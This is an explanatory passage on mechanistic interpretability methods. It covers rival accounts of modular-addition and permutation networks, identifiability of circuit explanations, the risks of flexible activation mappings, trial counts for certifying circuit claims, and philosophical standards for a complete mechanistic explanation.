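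These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings circular enough to include, and the share was at most 11.55% for networks of two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. A researcher could still measure distance irrelevance in one of them, but the result might not mean that the network was a clock or a pizza.

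### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

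A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. On the circle with frequency 3, adding 20 moves a number just past one full turn, so 0, 20 and 39 lie close together. A neuron that responds to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 20 and 39. A neuron with another frequency groups different numbers together. By adding up the evidence from several frequencies, the network can find the one answer consistent with all of them.

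McCracken and colleagues support this with results from networks of both attention types and from simpler networks without attention. In the first layer, the inputs to most neurons fit a sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*. Replacing neurons with fitted waves didn't lower accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In all the designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the algorithm requires.

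The clock and the pizza are still different mechanisms. Two accounts compete only if they describe a behaviour at the same level of detail, and McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock or pizza circuits could compute the features in their algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with different data structures. Their abstract account explains why the networks need several frequencies, but it doesn't predict whether 30 + 0 will get a weaker score than 15 + 15, so that difference in scores can still be used to tell the clock from the pizza.

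Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, present a more direct challenge. They argue that trained networks don't use the clock at all. Their argument starts from the wave-shaped neurons, whose input is

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

where φ<sub>L</sub> and φ<sub>R</sub> shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons as a group receive only the sum of the two embeddings, which is the start of the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the group receives both embeddings separately. Neither case gives the clock's angle sum at this stage.

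Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one circle in each of the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock, the neurons' inputs formed the disc expected of a pizza, with more than 99% of their variation in two dimensions. The neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close, which is the pattern a pizza produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the inputs that each neuron responded to most. The networks with fixed and ordinary attention gave very similar results.

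Their networks without attention show what the two measures detect. One design received the two embeddings already added together, and the other received them side by side. The side-by-side design had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the supposed signs of a clock, although it had no attention to do the multiplying. The wave formula suggests why. It equals

$$2\cos\frac{w(a-b)+\phi_L-\phi_R}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)+\phi_L+\phi_R}{2}$$

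so every neuron still has values of *a* − *b* at which it responds weakly. If φ<sub>L</sub> − φ<sub>R</sub> varies from neuron to neuron, these weak spots fall in different places and largely cancel out. Clock-like scores are therefore good evidence against a simple pizza but poor evidence for a clock.

The claim that the two transformer designs are nearly the same is less secure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured both quantities again, over all inputs, and found a large gap in gradient symmetricity, although they stressed that the results overlapped. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two transformer designs were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 for the two designs without attention. For distance irrelevance, the figures were 0.21 and 1.25. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in *a* + *b* itself, the term that a clock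 gets by multiplying. Several researchers worked on both this study and the one by McCracken and colleagues, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

The evidence that networks with fixed attention use the pizza algorithm is still strong. It is now doubtful that the clock algorithm describes networks with ordinary attention, which seem to begin much as the pizza does but add some multiplication and treat the two inputs less symmetrically. The trace correctly showed that the two published networks differ, but it was wrong to assume that a network without the trace must use the only other algorithm described at the time.

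### Wrong sums in language models

The mistakes a large language model makes in arithmetic can indicate how it handles numbers. If it stores a number as an approximate quantity, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. If it handles digits separately, a wrong answer may have one wrong digit and be far off in value. For example, if the right answer is 347, 345 would be a likely mistake under the first account, and 447 would be more likely under the second than it would otherwise be.

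Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first observed that models' numerical errors were often spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around its value. This suggested looking for representations of individual digits inside the models, which they did using probes (simple models trained to read information from activations) and interventions on those activations. From these internal tests, which provided stronger evidence than the errors, they concluded that language models represent each digit on its own circle of ten values.

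Many wrong answers fit both accounts. For example, 346 is close to 347 and also differs from it in only one digit. Answers next to a round number distinguish the accounts better. If the right answer is 400, then 399 is off by only 1 but has every digit wrong, while 500 is off by 100 but has only one digit wrong.

A model that writes each digit as a separate token can get a single digit wrong however it represented the number beforehand. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number below 1,000, so a one-digit error in an answer in that range is better evidence of how it represented the number.

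Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that most of GPT-J's wrong sums were off by exactly 10, which only partly fits the digit account. An error of 10 usually changes just the tens digit, but representing digits separately doesn't by itself explain why the tens digit goes wrong so much more often than the last one. Sums whose correct answer is in the nineties provide a further test, because adding 10 to 93 gives 103, which changes the tens digit and adds a new one. If errors of +10 are as common there as elsewhere, an error in one digit can't be the whole explanation. A model that represents numbers on circles that repeat every 10 could still make these errors.

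### Traces that mislead

A trace may come from a network's design instead of anything it learned. The network with fixed attention gives its two inputs equal weight, so it is likely to treat them symmetrically even before training. Its gradient symmetricity of 99.37% is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm it learned. An untrained network of the same design is the right control. If it also scores near 100%, researchers should put little trust in the measure. The logits' dependence on *a* − *b* is more informative, because random embeddings aren't arranged in circles and give no reason to expect the cosine factor.

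Even that factor only narrows the algorithm down to a family. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two circular embeddings' coordinates contains cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), so other methods that start by adding the embeddings can produce it too. For example, a network could multiply the average by a point at half the angle of each candidate answer and take the absolute value. The right answer would get the same score as before, but the wrong answers' scores would change. The candidate opposite the right one would score zero instead of a negative number. A researcher who recorded only the right answers' logits could not tell the two methods apart.

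A side effect is also weaker evidence for an explanation if it was noticed first and explained afterwards than if the explanation predicted it. Zhong and colleagues noticed the symmetrical gradients and the dependence on *a* − *b* before proposing the pizza algorithm to explain them, so neither observation tests that explanation on that network. The formula's fit to all the logits after isolating a circle is better evidence, because the formula also had to predict the scores of wrong answers. The most convincing test would use a newly trained network. The researcher would read the frequencies from its embeddings, calculate which sums should have the smallest leads, and only then look at the logits.

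Finally, an apparent byproduct may turn out to do some work. The network with fixed attention had three extra circles in its embeddings, one for each of the main three, on which every angle was doubled. Numbers almost opposite each other on a main circle were therefore neighbours on its partner. Zhong and colleagues call these *accompanying pizzas*. The score that each one gives to an answer is

$$A_c = -\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

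where *w* belongs to the main circle. When *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the main circle, the first cosine is close to −1, so the extra circle supports the right answer just where the main one is weakest. When *a* = *b* it opposes the right answer, but the main circle is strongest there.

The three extra circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, while the three main ones alone gave 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the extra circles play no significant role in the final predictions. They suggest that the network formed them early in training to compensate for its weaknesses and later came to rely on them less. But all six circles together gave 100%, so adding the extra circles corrects about ten of the 3,481 possible sums. They are part of the mechanism if the behaviour to be explained is that the network always adds correctly, but close to a byproduct if it is that the network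 usually does.

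## Choosing between rival explanations

Two explanations that contradict each other can both pass every test described so far. The usual scores don't prevent this, because each one measures how well a single explanation fits the network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a valid explanation. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

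### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates, tested two of them, and found 159 places in the network where one of the two had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, with at least one place for each algorithm.

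An even smaller network, invented here for illustration, shows how one circuit can have several readings. It takes inputs *a* and *b*, computes

$$h_1 = a+b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2a+2b-1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

and answers 1 if *y* is above 0.5.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR means "at least one input is 1, but not both". Each neuron takes three values, so a researcher can put the threshold between "no" and "yes" in two places. On the first reading, *h*₁ represents whether at least one input is 1, and *h*₂ represents whether both are. On the second, the roles are swapped. Both readings fit every row of the table.

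An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. If *h*₁ comes from a run with both inputs 0 and *h*₂ from a run with one input 1, then *y* is −2 and the network answers 0. The first reading, under which that value of *h*₁ means that neither input is 1, predicts this answer. The second predicts an answer of 1. There are six combinations of *h*₁ and *h*₂ values that don't normally occur, and only the first reading predicts the network's answer correctly for any of them, which it does for all six.

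Many of the 45,543 interpretations might fail a test like this, because Méloux and colleagues required them only to be consistent on ordinary inputs, but the 159 places had already passed one.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

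These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for a language model in some respects. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to catch a false explanation. The counts also treat the same algorithm in two places as a conflict, although a network may contain two copies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pretrained language models from three families by trying every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

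When a network contains two copies of a circuit, each is enough to produce the behaviour, so neither can be called the only circuit responsible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that all write the answer while the model reasons step by step. It also notes that the direction of patching affects which parts a researcher finds. If either of two parts is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both, corrupting one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Two researchers who patch in opposite directions can therefore report different circuits for the same network without either making a mistake.

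### Mappings that can fit anything

Before an interchange, the researcher must choose a mapping from the network's activations to the variables in the account. The mapping may assign whole neurons to variables, or rotate the activations first, as distributed alignment search does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the mapping can be any reversible function. The researcher applies the function to the activations, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, then applies the function in reverse.

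They proved that some mapping of this kind gives perfect interchange accuracy for any network and any algorithm, provided that:

1. the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
2. different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
3. in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
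5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can act as a lookup table. Under the second assumption, the swapped numbers determine which inputs they came from. Under the third, some state always leads to the answer the algorithm would give for that swap, and the mapping can return that state. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption nearly always holds for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding. They accept that the second and third can both fail in some settings.

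The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so they also tried to train one. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The mapping also worked, though less accurately, in two small trained models that had never learned the task. Since those models couldn't choose the right name, much of the interchange accuracy must have come from the mapping.

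One reply is that a lookup table shouldn't work on new cases. In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found low accuracy when the names in the test prompts had not appeared in training. But their mappings worked on new prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed this failure.

Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which is how a good measure should behave. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. That is weak support for the restriction if researchers have mostly looked only for linear representations, and non-linear ones have been found in small recurrent networks.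 Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear restriction but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear mapping was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) proves that under some conditions even linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed explanation. In one of its tasks, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A result like this discredits the mapping but doesn't test the explanation, because the real variable may still exist elsewhere in the model.

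A researcher should therefore choose the type of mapping before the test and use the same type for every rival explanation. Fitting the mapping to an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score it can produce by itself. If one explanation reaches a high score with a rotation and another needs a deep non-linear mapping to match it, the first has better support, though nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex mapping.

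### Running the test on which the rivals differ

The prediction sheet needs a column for every rival, including dull ones such as a mixture of two simpler cues. Once the researcher has filled it in, choosing between the rivals takes three steps:

1. Cross out the tests on which all the rivals agree.
2. Of the remaining tests, run the one on which the predictions differ most, relative to how much results usually vary between prompts.
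3. Drop the rivals that fail and repeat with the rest. If they all fail, the list was incomplete.

For the small XOR network, the first step eliminates every ordinary input, and the second selects one of the six swaps. A blank on the sheet means that an explanation made no prediction for that observation, and it is easy to count the observation against the explanation by mistake.

### How networks combine two shuffles

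A dispute about small networks shows why researchers should first set aside the predictions that rival explanations share. The networks learned to combine *permutations*, or ways of rearranging a row of items. Five cards, for example, can be shuffled in 120 ways. Given shuffles *a* and *b*, the network has to name *ab*, the single shuffle equivalent to doing *b* and then *a*. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles a group and call combining two of them multiplication.

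*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed a *matrix account*. One can assign each shuffle *a* a matrix ρ(*a*), a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

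$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is *ab*. For modular addition, this becomes the clock algorithm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. In their *coset account*, each neuron helps check one fact about the answer, such as whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1.

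The first shuffle moves that card to some position *k*. The second shuffle moves the card in some position *k′* to position 1. The card from position 5 therefore ends in position 1 exactly when *k* = *k′*. The neuron receives one number that depends on *k* and another that depends on *k′*:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first shuffle (*k*) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
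| From the second shuffle (*k′*) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers add up to zero only if *k* and *k′* match. A neuron in these networks outputs its total if that is positive, but outputs zero if the total is zero or negative. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the first neuron's total is negative, so if both output zero, the positions match. Checks like this for all 25 pairs of start and end positions identify the whole shuffle.

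A *coset* here is a set of shuffles that share a value of *k*, or of *k′*. Many neurons used other kinds of coset that are harder to picture, and some recorded only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of two-card swaps.

The table compares what the two accounts imply with what Stander and colleagues found in their networks.

| Evidence | Matrix account | Coset account | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
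| The logits follow the formula for the score | Yes | Yes, because counting shared cosets gives a similar pattern | Yes |
| The weights concentrate on a few representations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the parts in question ruins performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The embeddings store the matrices | Yes | No | Only the single number for odd or even |
| The hidden layer multiplies the matrices | Yes | No | Only for odd or even |
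| A neuron's input is nearly constant within a coset | No prediction | Yes | Yes, for the vast majority of neurons |
| Neurons for the same coset affect the output alike | No prediction | Yes | Correlation of 0.81, against about 0 for related but different cosets |
| Performance improves if neurons output absolute values | No prediction | Yes | Loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The first three rows contain much of the original evidence for the matrix account, but that evidence doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. The next two rows count against the matrix account, although they record failures to find something that Chughtai and colleagues said they had found. The two teams may partly have been describing the same weights, because a pattern that is constant on cosets can also be written as a weighted sum of entries from a few of these matrices. A researcher looking for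 matrix entries would therefore find traces of them even if the network never multiplied matrices.

The last row is the most striking result. If the useful information is whether a total is zero, discarding negative totals wastes half of it, so a neuron that outputs the absolute value should do better. Accuracy had little room to improve, but the loss fell by a factor of about five million. This improvement would be hard to guess without the coset account. But the matrix account made no prediction for that row, so it didn't fail. A more detailed version of it might have predicted the improvement, because a network can multiply numbers by adding and subtracting squares, and an absolute value resembles a square more than the original function does.

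Another of Stander and colleagues' tests gives little reason to prefer the coset account to matrix multiplication, because both should produce the same results. Reversing the sign of both embeddings left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one reduced it to zero, as the coset account predicts. Multiplying matrices should have the same effect, since two minus signs cancel in a product and a single one changes its sign.

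Stander and colleagues call the concentration on representations striking evidence, and they accept that the matrix algorithm would solve the task. They had noticed this concentration themselves at the start of their project, before they looked at cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later concluded that both teams had described the individual weights correctly but that neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer.

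That paper proposed a third account and tested it with a program that used the account to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. If the account is right, the proof should take less work than checking every pair of shuffles. On 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The account didn't hold for some of the networks, so even this carefully studied task may not have one explanation for every network that learns it.

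### How many trials a choice needs

Once a test separates two accounts, the researcher has to decide how many prompts to run. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, give a minimum. If a test must be sure to establish a true claim eventually, and must assert a false one with probability at most α, the average number of trials *N* satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

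Here *D*\* is the average evidence that one trial provides against the closest rival, using the mix of trials that makes this average largest. The rivals are all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and the closest is the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism with that mix. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the true account predicts that an intervention succeeds in 90% of trials, and its only rival predicts 60%. Each success is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely under the true account. Each failure is only 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely. The average evidence per trial is

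$$D^* = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226 \text{ nats}$$

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so the test needs at least about 13 trials on average. If the rival were true instead, establishing it would take at least about 10 trials.

The number rises quickly as the predictions move closer together:

| Success rate under the rival (true account: 90%) | Minimum average number of trials |
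|---|---|
| 30% | 4 |
| 60% | 13 |
| 80% | 82 |
| 85% | 275 |
| 89% | 5,700 |

Switching to a better test can therefore take far less work than running more trials of a weak one. If two accounts predict the same result for every available test, *D*\* is zero and no number of trials can separate them. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a network with feedback loops and one without had identical outputs, so testing their behaviour could not distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside the network was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

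Practical tests need more trials than the minimum. In He and colleagues' experiments on circuits, they needed 3.5 to 19 times as many. At the same ratios, a test with a minimum of 13 trials would need roughly 45 to 250. The trials must also be independent draws from the prompts the claim covers.

### Counting heads with a guarantee

He and colleagues applied their method to the smallest number of attention heads that can switch a model's answer. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last word of one prompt with the same heads' outputs on the other. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer in more than 90% of pairs.

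GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five other models with the same architecture needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at the task, so their answers didn't reveal the difference. The extra head can't be attributed to random seed, because the five models were also trained with a different recipe. The five differed from one another only in seed, however, and at a stricter threshold of 95%, some needed two heads and others three.

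They then tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on choosing between names, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test they registered a claim of the form "at most *k* heads are enough", the sets of heads they would try, and the expected number of trials. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The actual number fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

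That success rate does not show that claims about circuits are usually true, because He and colleagues chose claims that a pilot study had already suggested were true, and ran only those they expected to have the resources to test. The method is more useful for avoiding the common mistake of accepting a claim because at least one of many candidate sets passes. When they instead measured every candidate set on 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set passed, they accepted it 38% of the time even though it was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted it 16% of the time.

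Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more interventions than showing that one set works, because every smaller set has to be tested and fail. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

Such a certificate guarantees only the stated claim about the stated prompts. Three heads that can switch GPT-2 small's answer don't perform the whole task. They may be a convenient place to replace information that many earlier heads computed, and the certificate doesn't identify that information. Another set of the same size might work as well. The heads might also have switched the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, since He and colleagues checked only whether the answer changed. More trials would make the success rate more certain but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities.

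### When two accounts are really one

Two accounts may differ in detail and still describe the same procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two accounts are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Whether two accounts meet this criterion depends on their level of description. Every network that does the task carries out an account that specifies only which outputs follow from which inputs, but only one network carries out an account that lists every weight.

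Their method can compare two networks before anyone has explained either. It works as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism alone.
2. Measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this many times in both directions. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the score, called *congruity*, is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the score is 1.

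Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose mechanisms they had written. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. The score can therefore distinguish programs that share an approach, as well as the two approaches.

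On the John-and-Mary task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits the differences earlier researchers found between the two families' circuits. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if the mechanism were the same. The method also assumes that the parts outside the circuit have been correctly identified, so it can't independently check that circuit.

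Different circuits for one task aren't necessarily versions of the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing the input statistics produced circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. When the paper varied seven analysis choices instead, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. To find out whether two circuits can be treated as one, researchers should therefore run both on the same new prompts and remove the same parts from each.

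The right level of detail also depends on what someone wants to explain. Li and Subramani conclude that circuits made of whole heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate the mechanism for a particular task, while circuits made of single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. If the question is whether the network sorts at all, a program that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order can share a column on the prediction sheet, but they need separate columns if the next test will change the first number in the sorted list.

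## Judging whether an explanation is complete enough

Researchers can always add detail to an account of a network, so they need a way to decide which gaps matter. A list of all of GPT-2 small's weights, about 124 million of them, leaves nothing out, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

### What "complete" can mean

The most demanding standard is Craver's ideally complete description, which includes every relevant detail. Critics took this to mean that more detail always improves an explanation. Craver denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He points out that he had already called an ideally complete explanation unwieldy and accepted that people leave out details for good practical reasons.

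According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how far an account may fall short of the ideal depends on its purpose, since a mechanistic explanation can be more or less complete for different practical ends. The encyclopedia also says an explanation should help readers with the right background understand the behaviour, which a list of weights would not do.

In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan proposed a more exact standard, in which an explanation is complete relative to a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, describe a procedure that Kohár and Krickel developed from this idea. Suppose someone asks why a neuron's impulse peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

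1. Find the whole mechanism of the actual impulse.
2. Find the mechanisms of impulses that peak above 30 millivolts.
3. Pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the two that all the mechanisms with higher peaks share.

That list is the complete answer. It leaves out anything that only distinguishes a peak of 30 from a peak of 35, because the question was about every higher peak.

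For GPT-2 small, the question might be why it ranks Mary above John. Among ordinary prompts, the most similar case where it ranks John first is the same prompt ending in "Mary gave a drink to". There, the heads that detect repeats output a different name's position, the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from Mary, and the name movers copy "John". But Wang and colleagues also put John first by reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads alone, without changing the earlier heads. If the question covers that case too, the answer can omit the earlier heads, because only the changes in the later heads occur in both cases. The answer must include the earlier heads if the question covers only ordinary prompts. The wording of the question therefore determines how much of the circuit a complete answer has to mention.

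The published account doesn't explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than some other word, because it doesn't cover the model's failures on prompts about "the keys".

The procedure has a weakness as a test of an account because Step 1 requires the whole mechanism. Researchers can use it to decide which known details to leave out, but not to check whether they have missed any. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure an ideal and accept that real practice is much messier.

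Kohár and Krickel also suggest that one can stop breaking parts into smaller parts at the points where an intervention produces the behaviour with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues note that this may depend on which experimental tools are available. The suggestion is hard to apply to a network, where changing one weight takes no more effort than changing a whole head, so "effort" would have to mean something else, such as the size of the change.

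A complete answer can be abstract. Krickel and colleagues' main example is a study of Alzheimer's disease that represented each patient's brain as a network of 90 regions, with links between regions whose activity was synchronised. Patients with poorer cognitive scores had lost more connections in the regions that are normally the best connected. Krickel and colleagues argue that listing every connection in every patient would not improve this explanation, because the individual connections differ from brain to brain, while the loss of well-connected hubs is common to all of them. They accept that the evidence is so far correlational and that further details might matter. An account of a neural network that describes the steps but not the attention heads that carry them out could be complete in the same way, if the question is about all networks that carry out those steps.

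Another standard is whether the listed parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour quantitatively. A biologist can build a simulation from parts with their measured properties and check whether it gives the right numbers. Running the circuit alone is a similar test for a neural network, and the faithfulness score is the result. This can reveal a gap that nobody would notice by reading the account, such as a missing part that leaves the signal too weak. But it shows only that the listed parts are sufficient. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit is more complete than the one they published, although it lacks the backup heads.

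### Is there a rule for leaving things out?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no rule for telling good explanations from bad ones that also describe parts and how they change. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, when neurotransmitters from other cells reach it. She describes this process in four ways. The right-hand column adds a rough equivalent of each for GPT-2 small.

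| Description of the neuron | What is wrong with it | Equivalent for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Channels open in turn along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and the cell releases neurotransmitters | Nothing, since this is the textbook account | Heads detect the repeated name and steer other heads away from it |
| Arriving neurotransmitters make the membrane vibrate, and calcium enters after the vibration | It puts a side effect in place of a cause | A direction that varies with the repeated name, but affects nothing, produces the answer |
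| The cell has four quarters, and each changes the state of the next | The parts are arbitrary | The model has four blocks of three layers, and each changes the state of the next |
| Every atom moves according to the laws of physics | It is far too detailed | The full list of weights and multiplications |

Mechanists agree that the last three are bad explanations. They say an explanation should describe causes, divide the system into its natural parts and stay at the right level. Franklin-Hall replies that these requirements restate the problem, and that nobody has turned them into tests that the bad explanations fail.

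Arbitrary parts are the hardest to exclude. Under Craver's test, a part is a genuine component if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole, and setting off the behaviour of the whole can change the part. A quarter of a neuron passes this test. So does a block of three layers in GPT-2 small, since damaging it changes the model's answer and changing the prompt changes its activations. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring that a part's relevant properties stay stable wherever the whole behaviour does, but finds that a correctly described quarter of a neuron meets this requirement too. She objects to allowing only the parts that scientists already accept, because this only reports what scientists do.

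She also raises a difficulty she calls the *stop problem*. Mechanists think that opening a black box improves an explanation. Opening the boxes inside it should then improve the explanation further, and so on down to the atoms. A mechanist who stops one level down has to say what stopping there gains, or at least why it loses nothing. Someone who prefers explanations at the level of physics can say that scientists stop early only because human minds can't take in the rest.

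Asking "Why this rather than that?" partly settles how much detail an explanation needs. It excludes most atomic detail, because the exact position of an atom rarely distinguishes all the cases in which a neuron fires from all those in which it doesn't. But it doesn't settle whether the explanation should describe attention heads or blocks of layers. If someone asks why a model answered "Mary" rather than "John", it is true to say that the third block was in one state rather than another.

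The tests in the prediction sheet give a practical reason to prefer heads, because an account in terms of four blocks predicts almost nothing about the effect of a second mention of Mary or a reversed position signal. A defender of the blocks could describe their states in more detail until the predictions matched, but that description would then contain the heads under another name. Franklin-Hall could answer that this assumes, without proof, that heads are the more natural way to describe a block. She concludes only that the philosophical account of mechanistic explanation is "a story half-told", not that mechanistic explanation is mistaken.

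Hu and colleagues ask researchers to treat their choice of parts, whether neurons, attention heads or patterns across many neurons, as a hypothesis and to check it against the levels above and below. In one experiment they cite, neuroscientists could still read task information from the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. A description in terms of selective neurons would have missed that information. They also cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders may learn different individual features that together cover much the same space. An explanation built on single features could then depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

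Wang and colleagues mostly assumed that the attention head was the right unit of analysis. Heads are a natural unit in the design of a transformer, but after training, one function may be spread across parts of several heads, or a single head may perform several functions.

### Explanatory faithfulness and virtues

A circuit score compares the circuit's outputs with the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and propose a stricter standard. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to a model, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it implies at each layer match the model's activations there. By this standard, long multiplication is an unfaithful explanation of how a slide rule works, even if both always give the same product.

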